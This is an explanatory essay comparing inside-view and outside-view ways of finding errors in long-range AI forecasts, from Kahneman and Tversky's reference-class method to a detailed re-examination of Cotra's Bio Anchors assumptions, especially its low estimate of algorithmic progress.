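# Inside-view and outside-view methods for finding how long-range AI forecasts could fail

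## Two ways to look for the flaw in a forecast

A long-range AI forecast is an estimate, years or decades ahead, of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence. Many of these forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do practically all the cognitive work people do. Others are about transformative AI, which changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Funders and researchers plan around the dates, so they have reason to look for mistakes in a forecast long before events show whether it was right.

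Taking the inside view means checking a forecast's stated assumptions and reasoning against direct evidence. Taking the outside view means doubting or adjusting the forecast on general grounds, such as how similar forecasts fared, how hard forecasting is, or what may happen that nobody has foreseen.

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released a draft report estimating when transformative AI would arrive. In January 2021 she held an online question session, *AMA* (2021), short for "ask me anything". There the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked her to suppose that the report was wrong in some important way and to consider how anyone could find that out at the time. One way was to show that an explicit assumption in the model was false. Ngo's own main doubt was of this kind. He thought it infeasible to build AGI with the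 algorithms available in 2020. The other way was to argue, from the general difficulty of predicting the future, that a paradigm shift or a crucial consideration probably lay ahead, even if nobody yet knew what it was. A paradigm shift here means a change in how people build AI that makes the quantities in the forecast a poor guide to progress. A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that would overturn the conclusion rather than adjust it. Ngo asked Cotra which of the two kinds of objection worried her more.

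Cotra answered that she spent most of her energy on the inside view, because finding a flaw in a stated assumption is more likely to show which way to move the estimate. If computing gets cheaper faster than a model assumes, for instance, the predicted date moves earlier. General doubts don't show which way to move the estimate, and they can conflict. The difficulty of forecasting is a reason to spread probability over more years, including very near ones. But predictions that something extraordinary will happen very soon have a bad record, which is a reason to put little probability on the near ones.

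Aryeh Englander, another participant, asked whether the two doubts together should spread the probability out and put somewhat more of it on later dates. Cotra called this fair. She wrote that she often made her range of dates wider than felt reasonable to her, but that thinking further about such doubts was usually less productive. Englander agreed but still worried about the lamppost problem, in which people search where the light is, regardless of where the lost thing may be. If unknown factors affect the probabilities, Englander preferred to build them into the forecast or at least acknowledge them openly, and granted that Cotra probably did acknowledge them. Cotra's argument is about how a researcher can best use the next hour, which may not be to work on the largest source of error, Englander's concern.

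Another answer in the same session shows how they can differ. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped to write the AI 2027 scenario, had asked Cotra to imagine that transformative AI arrived in 2025 and to explain what had happened. Cotra replied that she would probably have overestimated how large a model was needed and how much experience it needs before it learns whether it did well. More fundamentally, she would have given too much weight to AI's small revenues and fairly smooth progress up to then. Imagining a failure turned a vague worry into a list of specific possible errors, but they all involved things she had already thought about.

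### Where the two terms come from

The distinction is older than AI forecasting and was first drawn in statistical terms. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report for the American military's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) separated two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand: for a new novel, the author, the style and the plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out: the sales of novels in general. They argued that people who plan a project usually take an "internal approach" and think about the parts of the specific problem. This produces estimates that are too low, because a building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Even if each mishap is unlikely, the chance of at least one can be substantial. With ten independent risks of 5% each, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

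In the "external approach", the planner starts from how long similar projects usually take instead of searching for what might go wrong. Statisticians call the set of similar past cases a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it the base rate.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses the names "inside view" and "outside view" and attributes overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. Its example, which circulates online as *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, dates from 1976. Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked the members to write down how many months they needed to finish a complete draft, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall other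 teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up, and that he could think of none among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average in resources and potential. The team continued anyway and finished about eight years later.

In a later retelling, *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman added two details that affect how much the story proves. The expert, Seymour Fox, had himself given an estimate within the optimistic range, and had not connected what he knew of other teams with his own until Kahneman asked. Kahneman also called the close match between Fox's figures and the result "surely a fluke", and one project can't show that a method works in any case. His more general argument for the outside view was that a well-chosen reference class shows a forecaster roughly where the answer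 lies, and may reveal that the inside view is nowhere near it.

The original method did not ask forecasters to throw away what they knew about the case. Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for combining the two kinds of information:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ (rho) measures how well the forecaster's predictions match outcomes, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and the average for its category is 4,000. The editor believes that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so his 80% converts to a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. An editor with no ability to predict sales would have a ρ of 0 and should give the category average for every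 book.

This narrow, statistical sense remains in use. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes how planners adopted it as "reference class forecasting", which the American Planning Association encouraged in 2005. Amstat News (2026), the magazine of American statisticians, explains the method with the question of how many of 100 similar projects finished on time and on budget. "Danny and I really screwed up when we named this the outside view," said Dan Lovallo, Kahneman's co-author, in *How to take the 'outside view'* (2019), an episode of McKinsey's *Bias busters* series. Listeners took the name to mean an outsider's opinion, but the two men had meant statistical data. In the same episode, Lovallo described forecasting films' box office takings from their similarity to a reference class of 40 others and from ordinary facts such as budget, with an average error of 25%.

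Forecasters have no earlier arrivals of AGI to use for comparison. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant distributional data, meaning data on the outcomes of similar cases. They gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a nearly unique problem, where the expert must rely on singular information alone, meaning evidence about the particular case. The date of AGI looks much more like the leukemia question than like the sales of a novel.

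They also offered a partial solution, which was to compare budget overruns instead of costs. The costs of developing very different technologies are hard to compare, but the percentages by which such projects exceed their budgets are easier to compare, because overruns reflect how realistic planners tend to be. Similarly, anyone who doubts an AI forecast can measure how far past technology forecasts missed, even though there are no past AGIs to study.

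Ngo's "outside view" is broader than any of this. In Kahneman's account, the curriculum team failed to allow for a run of divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that nobody could have listed beforehand. Fox's estimate of seven to ten years already included the effect of such surprises, without identifying them, because it was based on other teams that had suffered their own. An argument that some unknown paradigm shift will probably upset an AI forecast has no comparable record behind it, unless someone supplies one. It gives a reason to expect surprises but doesn't indicate their size or direction, which is why Cotra found arguments of this kind hard to turn into numbers.

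### Kokotajlo's case for dropping the term

Five months after that exchange, Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" altogether. In Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he listed, from memory of what he put at hundreds of conversations, the things he had heard people do under that name. A selection:

| Practice | How a forecaster might use it |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Work out a probability from how often similar events happened in similar situations |
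| Trend extrapolation | Extend the growth of world output to estimate when AGI comes |
| Deference to the many | Adopt the answer of an expert survey or a market |
| Bias correction | Add some years because people who study AI tend to expect it soon |
| Anti-weirdness heuristic | Discount a claim because it sounds like science fiction |

He made a matching list for "inside view", which ranged from detailed causal models to trusting a few chosen people. Cotra's forecasting model appeared on both lists. He explained that it looks like an inside view compared with a simple extrapolation of economic growth, but like an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

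Kokotajlo objected partly that the term "outside view" makes it hard to tell what a claim is based on. Someone who says that AGI soon is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset or only a feeling that the idea is strange. His more serious objection was that research supports using reference classes in certain conditions, but people treated it as support for practices it had never tested. He gave the example of a forecaster who notices a bias in one direction and shifts the estimate the other way. The forecaster chooses the size of the shift by intuition and ignores every other bias that might matter, so the method has little in common with correcting an estimate from data. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He did not object to the methods themselves but wanted people to name the one they were using.

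He opened with a remark he had heard, that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's power) must rely on the outside view because no one has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would be more useful if there had been many past takeoffs. He is clearly right if "outside view" is used in its narrow sense, and Kahneman and Tversky's leukemia example illustrates the same point.

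Not all readers who later reviewed *Taboo "Outside View"* on the forum LessWrong were persuaded. One thought the ban was too absolute, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" but nobody gives up those words, and suggested that speakers pause and consider saying which method they mean. Kokotajlo called that version very sensible but stood by his own. A better reply came from another reader, who liked the essay but kept using both terms. This reader said that outside-view methods involve looking for patterns and the general shape of things, while inside-view methods rely on mechanisms and specific claims about how things work. The labels mark that difference without implying that either kind of method is more scientific.

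That reply answers the charge that the lists are a jumble, and it fits Ngo's question well, but it doesn't answer the charge of borrowed authority. An appeal to the history of failed predictions is only as trustworthy as its cases, so a critic who makes one should be ready to say which cases they are, how many there are and how closely they resemble the forecast in question. The EA Forum wiki entry *Inside vs. outside view* describes another use of the two terms, to contrast a view someone reaches alone with one that takes account of other people's disagreement.

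### What forecasters disagree about

Critics who take the inside view can still attack quite different things. Cotra, in a reply to Kokotajlo, distinguished three sources of disagreement using the example of an imaginary Bob who disputes Alice's forecast.

Bob may know more than Alice about a parameter, a number she feeds into her model. He might have studied computer hardware and concluded that optical computing will make progress faster than she assumed. If his work is good, Alice will often thank him and adopt his number.

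Bob may instead propose a better structure for the model, changing which quantities it contains or how they are connected. For example, Alice may have guessed how spending on AI would grow, while Bob models how early AI systems earn money that companies put back into research. Alice may hesitate to adopt all of Bob's version, because she may have relied on one simplification that makes her forecast too cautious to offset another that makes it too bold, and Bob has fixed only one of them. Cotra thought Bob could often win the argument anyway.

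Two forecasters may also agree on the facts and the structure but disagree about how much weight each consideration deserves. Cotra's report combined several hypotheses about how much computation transformative AI would need, and no measurement determined how much probability each should get. She thought most large, lasting disagreements about AI timelines were of this kind, including hers with Kokotajlo. He largely accepted that diagnosis, and he gave less weight than she did to the hypothesis that training requires long stretches of experience.

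Disputes over weights are the hardest to settle because the reasoning happens in what Cotra called "hard-to-access mental alchemy", and because each judgment is connected to dozens of others. For example, a person's view of how suddenly AI could advance affects how they interpret its present revenues, which affects the date they forecast. Persuasion takes long conversations, and an argument that persuades one person may not persuade another. Cotra suggested betting on nearer events, but people fear losing on a technicality because they could be right about the larger question and still wrong about how it would show up in the nearer event. Surveying people whom the other side respects might also help, if those people have heard the best arguments for both positions and thought about them reasonably hard.

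She believed that people in her circle neglected facts and model structure because they thought the weights mattered most. She thought they were partly right but underestimated how slowly people change their minds about weights. This is a reason to start looking for flaws in the parameters, where a correction takes less effort and is more likely to last, though the biggest flaw may lie elsewhere. Kahneman and Tversky had already noted that a mathematical model does not remove intuition from a forecast, because someone still chooses the variables, their importance and their starting values.

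### Dates, probabilities and computation

Most serious AI forecasts give a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible dates. For example, a forecast might put 10% on arrival by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, leaving 20% for later or never. The median is the date that splits the probability in half, here 2050. Readers can easily mistake it for a prediction that AI will arrive that year. In 2021, Kokotajlo gave a median of about 2032, so he thought arrival after 2032 was as likely as arrival by then.

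The width of a distribution matters as much as its middle. Kahneman and Tversky imagined a publisher who gives a textbook a 1% chance of selling fewer than 3,000 copies and a 1% chance of selling more than 25,000, which makes the range between them a 98% confidence interval. If such intervals were well calibrated, the truth would fall outside them about 2% of the time. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky cited, it typically did so more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters did far better when predicting the next day's temperature, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to constant repetition and quick feedback. AGI forecasters have neither, because they get only one outcome, possibly decades later.

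These ranges are narrow partly because experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, which means their distributions cover only part of the uncertainty. This problem matters especially for computer models of AI progress. A model can run thousands of times with different parameters and produce a wide spread of dates, but if every run has the same structure, the spread leaves out the chance that the structure is wrong.

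Many AI forecasts also count computation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a model, the process in which it learns from data, takes a very large number of these operations. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 32 years on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 12 days on a thousand such chips working together perfectly.

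Because the numbers are so large, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is three orders of magnitude larger than one of 10²⁴, or a thousand times as large. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying a training run's computation by the gain in efficiency since some base year. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since then, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ of effective compute.

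A flaw in one number can shift a forecast by years. Suppose a forecast overestimates the effective compute that AGI requires by three orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, the predicted date is six years too late. If it grows tenfold every five years, the date is fifteen years too late.

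## The Bio Anchors forecast of 2020, checked assumption by assumption

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, is usually called Bio Anchors. It splits the question of when transformative AI will arrive into two that a forecaster can work on separately: how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and how much computation developers will be able to afford each year. The forecast date is the year in which they can afford enough. When Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong, she warned that she had worked mostly on this structure and that many of the numbers were still unsettled.

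Ajeya Cotra explained her reasoning in 2021 on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research. By transformative AI she meant software that would make the world economy double about every two and a half years instead of every 25. She used the date when the computation to train it would become affordable as a proxy for when it would arrive. AI might transform the economy sooner, through many cheaper specialised systems, or later, if developers had the computation but lacked the right training data. She preferred this approach to extrapolating from AI's past achievements, because people disagree about how to measure them. She had heard people argue that transformative AI was a thousand years away because AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, and that it was a couple of years away because AI had already mastered vision, hearing and language.

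### From the brain to the cost of training

Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated how much computing power it would take to do what a human brain does at the same speed. In his central estimate, each synapse (a connection between two nerve cells) fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP, which comes to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Nerve cells may also do complicated processing internally, but the brain has roughly a thousand synapses for every nerve cell, so each cell would have to do more than a thousand times a synapse's work to change the total much. Cotra put the uncertainty in the estimate at a couple of orders of magnitude.

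Cotra compared human inventions with their natural counterparts to judge how much more computation a machine might need than a brain. Eyes are sharper and smaller than cameras and take fewer resources to make, while solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves but take far more resources to produce. On balance, she guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

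Training such a model takes far more compute than running it for a second, and the six anchors are different guesses at how much training compute is needed. The weights in the table come from Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), a critique that lists Cotra's numbers alongside his own.

| Anchor | What training would have to match | Rough cost in FLOP | Weight |
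|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes in 30 years of growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized model with quick feedback | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with slower feedback | Between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with very slow feedback | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Between lifetime and evolution | 10% |
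| Evolution | What all our ancestors' nervous systems computed, back to the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra assigned the other 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would have been enough in 2020, and gradually reduced that share to 3% by 2100.

The three neural network anchors differ in horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs before it learns whether it did well. Researchers had found that larger models need more pieces of data, roughly in proportion to their size. But a piece of data can be a single word that a language model tries to predict, a ten-minute game of StarCraft, or, in the extreme case, an animal's whole life, where success means leaving offspring. If the number of pieces of data stays fixed, lengthening each one from a second to an hour multiplies the training compute by 3,600, and lengthening it to a year multiplies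 it by about 30 million, enough to cover the whole range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, even the low figure amounts to 10¹⁵ seconds of experience, or about 30 million years.

Cotra also assigned lower probability to the cheapest possibilities. She reasoned that if a transformative model cost only a million dollars, somebody would very probably have built one already, but she did not draw the same conclusion for a model costing $30 billion. People who expected transformative AI within five years complained that this came close to ruling out their view in advance.

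### Three trends and a date

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, far less than most of the anchors require. Cotra projected three trends that would close the gap.

Cotra assumed that a developer with a good chance of building something extraordinary would pay about $1 billion for a training run in 2020, rising to 1% of GDP, around a trillion dollars, by about 2050. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years at first and then more slowly. Hardware had improved by 12 orders of magnitude in 75 years, and she allowed for six more over the next 80. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until it reached a limit. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" when setting the limits.

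Combining the trends with the weighted anchors gave a probability for each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reported in 2022 that the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050.

### The trends against the record

In February 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, revisited the forecast. He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card for Tom Davidson's successor to the model, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, compared with the factor of about 3.6 that Cotra and Davidson had expected.

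Bio Anchors was close on spending and the price of computing, so it more or less predicted the giant data centres of the 2020s. It left out the growing length of training runs, and actual computation therefore grew somewhat faster than forecast, by a factor of 3.6 a year. That happens to equal its forecast for effective compute. The large error was in algorithmic progress, where Bio Anchors forecast that efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year and it improved by a factor of about 3.

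A rough check supports the figure for real computation. Multiplying GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP by 3.6 each year for five years gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released in 2025, according to the LessWrong post *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026).

A simplified example shows how the errors change the forecast date. Suppose a transformative model needs 10³⁵ FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the gap closes in 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years. Cotra's figures imply that real computation grows about 2.8 times a year, which is the expected g of 3.6 divided by 1.3, the yearly gain from better algorithms. With the two factors split, each error can be corrected separately.

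| Rates used | Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected in 2020 | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Only real computation corrected | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone removes nearly nine of the ten years. The example starts from 2042 rather than Cotra's 2052, partly because it keeps growth rates constant. In her model, spending rises fastest in the first few years, and progress in hardware and algorithms slows as they approach their limits.

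Other recent estimates are as fast or faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts yearly growth at about 5 times for training compute and 2 to 6 times for algorithmic efficiency, which together would make 10 to 30 times. These sources share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but all of their estimates are well above 3.6.

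An input to the forecast has proved wrong so far, but the forecast date may still be right. Transformative AI could arrive in 2052 if it needs far more computation than the example assumes.

### The study behind the low figure

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained six leading image classifiers released from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 record holder on ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency improved by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year.

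In a passage of her report that Alexander reprints, Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure them, a 2013 report by Katja Grace on six areas of computing, and she relied on another researcher's summary of it, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

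She then adjusted these figures towards slower progress. Image recognition was a narrow problem with a clear score, and large groups of researchers could work directly on improving it. They could not do that for a transformative model, because none existed. The computation needed to train one could fall only as a side effect of other work, and halving it might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. So she lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, an efficiency gain of 22% to 41% a year. She added that readers might reasonably adjust it by a different amount, or in the other direction.

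The adjustment was the smaller part of the error. With Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted rate, the gap in the example closes in about 18 years instead of 22. Replacing their rate with a tripling every year shortens that to 13. The adjustment therefore added about four years and the study's own figure about five, so Cotra would still have been far off if she had copied the best evidence she had.

Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings. Later work showed that measured progress can be an order of magnitude faster on hard tasks, such as advancing the best language models, than on easy ones. Cotra had expected the narrow benchmark to exaggerate progress, but it understated progress. Estimates also depend on the method of measurement. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), whose work Tadepalli (2026) draws on in *Efficiency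 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also studied ImageNet and found that the compute requirement halved every nine months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.5 each year.

### What researchers can measure now

The corrected factor of 3 is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that support it, with estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months, but then questions what such numbers measure. Anson Ho surveyed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found that the estimates' error ranges run from 1.1 times a year to 300 times a year. His best guess was 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50.

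The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and plot how much computation successive models needed to reach it. With few models, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the computation. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain every month, or a gain of about 240 million times a year. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, which requires assumptions that may be false. One of Ho's own papers assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times lower than the paper's estimate.

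Researchers also use "algorithmic progress" to mean different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025. Developers who are catching up can save a great deal of compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A developer trying to build the first transformative model would have no larger model to copy, so the catch-up rate probably overstates the progress that matters for Cotra's question.

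A more basic problem is that algorithmic progress may not be separate from growth in computation. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of this gain. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

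They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. Ho reports that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times for training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times for runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the scale of 2023 and attributed most of the gains they could account for to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Their experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this result depends on extending the curves about 100,000-fold, to 10²³. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses Meta's LLaMA models to estimate yearly gains of about 4 to 8 times, but it had too little data to test whether the rate depends on scale.

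If Gundlach and colleagues are right, Bio Anchors has a structural fault as well as a wrong number. Cotra projected algorithmic progress and spending as separate trends and multiplied them. But if larger training runs produce much of the measured progress, that progress will slow when spending growth slows, and the fast rates of the 2020s are a poor guide to later decades. A forecaster who simply replaces 1.3 with 3 would then overestimate progress in those decades.

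Even allowing for the remaining uncertainty, the original figure is wrong for the period up to now. If real computation grows 3.6 times a year, the gap in the example closes in 14 years with algorithmic gains of 2 times a year, and in fewer than 8 with gains of 10 times a year.

### The amount of computation required

No one can properly check the anchors until someone trains a transformative model, but later systems give some evidence about them. Taken at face value, the lifetime anchor implies that training such a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ and GPT-5 more than twice that, yet the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight because machine learning models had always taken longer than people to learn a task, and so far her doubt looks justified.

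Cotra told Filan that she would put much more weight on the short-horizon anchor if a model learned a long-horizon task with much less computation than the horizon implied. Alexander points to measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which show how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time it takes a person. By early 2026 the best systems could do tasks that take a person hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. METR's time horizon describes what a trained model can do, not how much feedback it needed in training, which is what Cotra's horizon length describes. Still, developers train these systems largely by having them predict the next word, which has about the shortest possible horizon. Their ability to do hours of work suggests that Cotra put too much weight on the long horizons.

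Alexander thinks the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and the most plausible one is near the average. Cotra's own checks partly support him. The median barely moved when she gave all the anchors equal weight or kept only the neural network ones, although equal weights did change the probabilities for the next five and ten years. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that averaging helps only when each estimate comes from a sound method. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already made a similar case against the whole method.

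Cotra called the brain estimate the most important parameter because it affects every anchor. But a tenfold error in it shifts the forecast date by less than two years if effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, and by about one year if it grows 10.7 times. This shift is the same however far available compute is from the requirement, whereas an error in the growth rate shifts the date more the longer that gap takes to close.

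Bio Anchors also left out test-time compute, the computation an AI model uses while working on a problem. This became important in 2024, when developers found that models gave better answers if they used more of it. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* credits test-time compute with much of the recent speed-up, noting that GPT-5 took at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times more than the one before. Alexander replies in effect that the change is too small to show up on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. Ho's survey supports Alexander, at least for the early reasoning models, which gained roughly a factor of ten in efficiency on science and mathematics tests, equal to about one year's growth at the corrected rate.

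### Where the model put its uncertainty

Cotra estimated the computation required with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the uncertain quantities many times and collects the results. These spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She used a single value per year for each of spending, the price of computing and algorithmic progress. When Filan asked how much error might come from outside the model, Cotra said it was considerable but probably smaller than the uncertainty within it.

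The error from a wrong growth rate can eventually become large even against a range of 22 orders of magnitude. Growth of 10.7 times a year is about three times the 3.6 that Cotra expected, and the difference compounds every year. After ten years the forecast is nearly five orders of magnitude too low, and after 22 years it is more than ten orders too low.

The wrong rate of algorithmic progress entered Cotra's forecast twice, because one of her safeguards also depended on it. Someone making the brain argument in 1960 or 2010 could have arrived at much the same requirement, even though algorithms were worse then. To allow for this, Cotra made her range for model size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction wouldn't make much difference. Ten years of progress is a factor of 14 at 1.3 times a year, but a factor of 59,000 at 3 times a year.

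Forecasters usually find out which assumptions deserve more work through a sensitivity analysis, in which they vary each assumption in turn and see how far the result moves. Cotra did this informally. She published a conservative version of her forecast with a median of about 2090 and an aggressive one with a median of about 2040, and gave readers a spreadsheet to experiment with. During the interview with Filan, she changed some inputs on the spot. Starting with $100 billion of spending instead of $1 billion raised the chance of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Doubling spending every year instead of every two and a half years raised the chance by 2036 from 20% to 25%. Removing algorithmic progress lowered the chance by 2036 from about 20% to 12%.

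The last of these tests showed that algorithmic progress mattered, but it covered only slower progress, and the change was fairly small. On the logarithmic scale that determines the dates, going from a factor of 1.3 to no progress is less than a third as large a change as going from 1.3 to the actual factor of 3.

Tadepalli applies a formal version of this check to a different model, of whether AI could accelerate its own development through better software alone, without more computers or human researchers. Tadepalli gave each of six inputs a probability distribution, ran the model 200,000 times and calculated how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear if an input's true value were known. The figure was 45% for the rate of efficiency progress and 24% for the other five inputs together. Self-sustaining acceleration never happened in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency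 progress, but it happened in 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth.

Alexander thinks that a similar analysis of Bio Anchors would plausibly have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and made Cotra less certain that AI was far off. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast made in 2026. He is probably right that the analysis would have identified the parameter, but it might not have fixed the forecast, because the result depends on the range the forecaster enters. The evidence Cotra cited in 2020 gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. In the example, the gap closes in 17 to 22 years with that range and in 13 years with the corrected rate. The analysis would have given her reason to spend more time on algorithmic progress, but she would have needed new research to learn how fast it was.

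### Critics who noticed

Some readers did question the forecast's weak point, its estimate of algorithmic progress. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist mainly argued that the whole model depended on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, continuing for decades. Almost as an aside, Nostalgebraist added that the estimate of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers and that Cotra, who admitted to having spent little time on it, had "spent time on the wrong things". Nostalgebraist gave this as another reason to distrust the forecast and did not say that progress would be faster. As Alexander notes, the objection about Moore's law has mattered little so far, and the forecast went wrong because of its estimate of algorithmic progress.

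A reviewer on LessWrong thought the *Draft report on AI timelines* was the best thing ever written on the subject, but expected transformative AI to need less computation than Cotra estimated and worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected.

Hobbhahn quantified the same doubt in 2022, with two more years of data. He thought progress was faster in transformers than in image models, and that Cotra's figure also left out improvements in the software that runs on AI chips. He shortened the halving time to between 1.3 and 1.6 years, and his version of the model gave a median of 2036. He also said the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computing, instead of distributions that change over time.

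His date was much closer to current expectations than his rate of progress was to the measured rate. A halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years means gains of 54% to 70% a year, still far below the measured 200%. Much of his shift towards an earlier date came from assuming that a transformative model could be smaller than the brain, whereas Cotra had assumed it would be ten times larger, and from moving weight away from the evolution and genome anchors. He made one correction towards later dates, that hardware would improve more slowly than Cotra assumed. He withdrew it in 2023 because it had ignored the less precise arithmetic that AI chips use to work faster. By then his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

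Cotra's later revisions went in the same direction. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. In early 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence) that forecasts she had made that January about AI's ability to write software already looked much too conservative.

### A premortem that found different flaws

In a premortem, people assume that a plan or forecast has failed and then explain how it happened. Cotra did this when Kokotajlo asked her to imagine transformative AI arriving in 2025. She expected to find that she had overestimated the model size and horizon length required, and that about 10 trillion parameters and a horizon of about one token (a word or piece of a word) would have been enough. The system would probably be a scaled-up model that predicts text or code, perhaps combined with simple planning or search. It might be a coding model that quickly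 trained more powerful successors.

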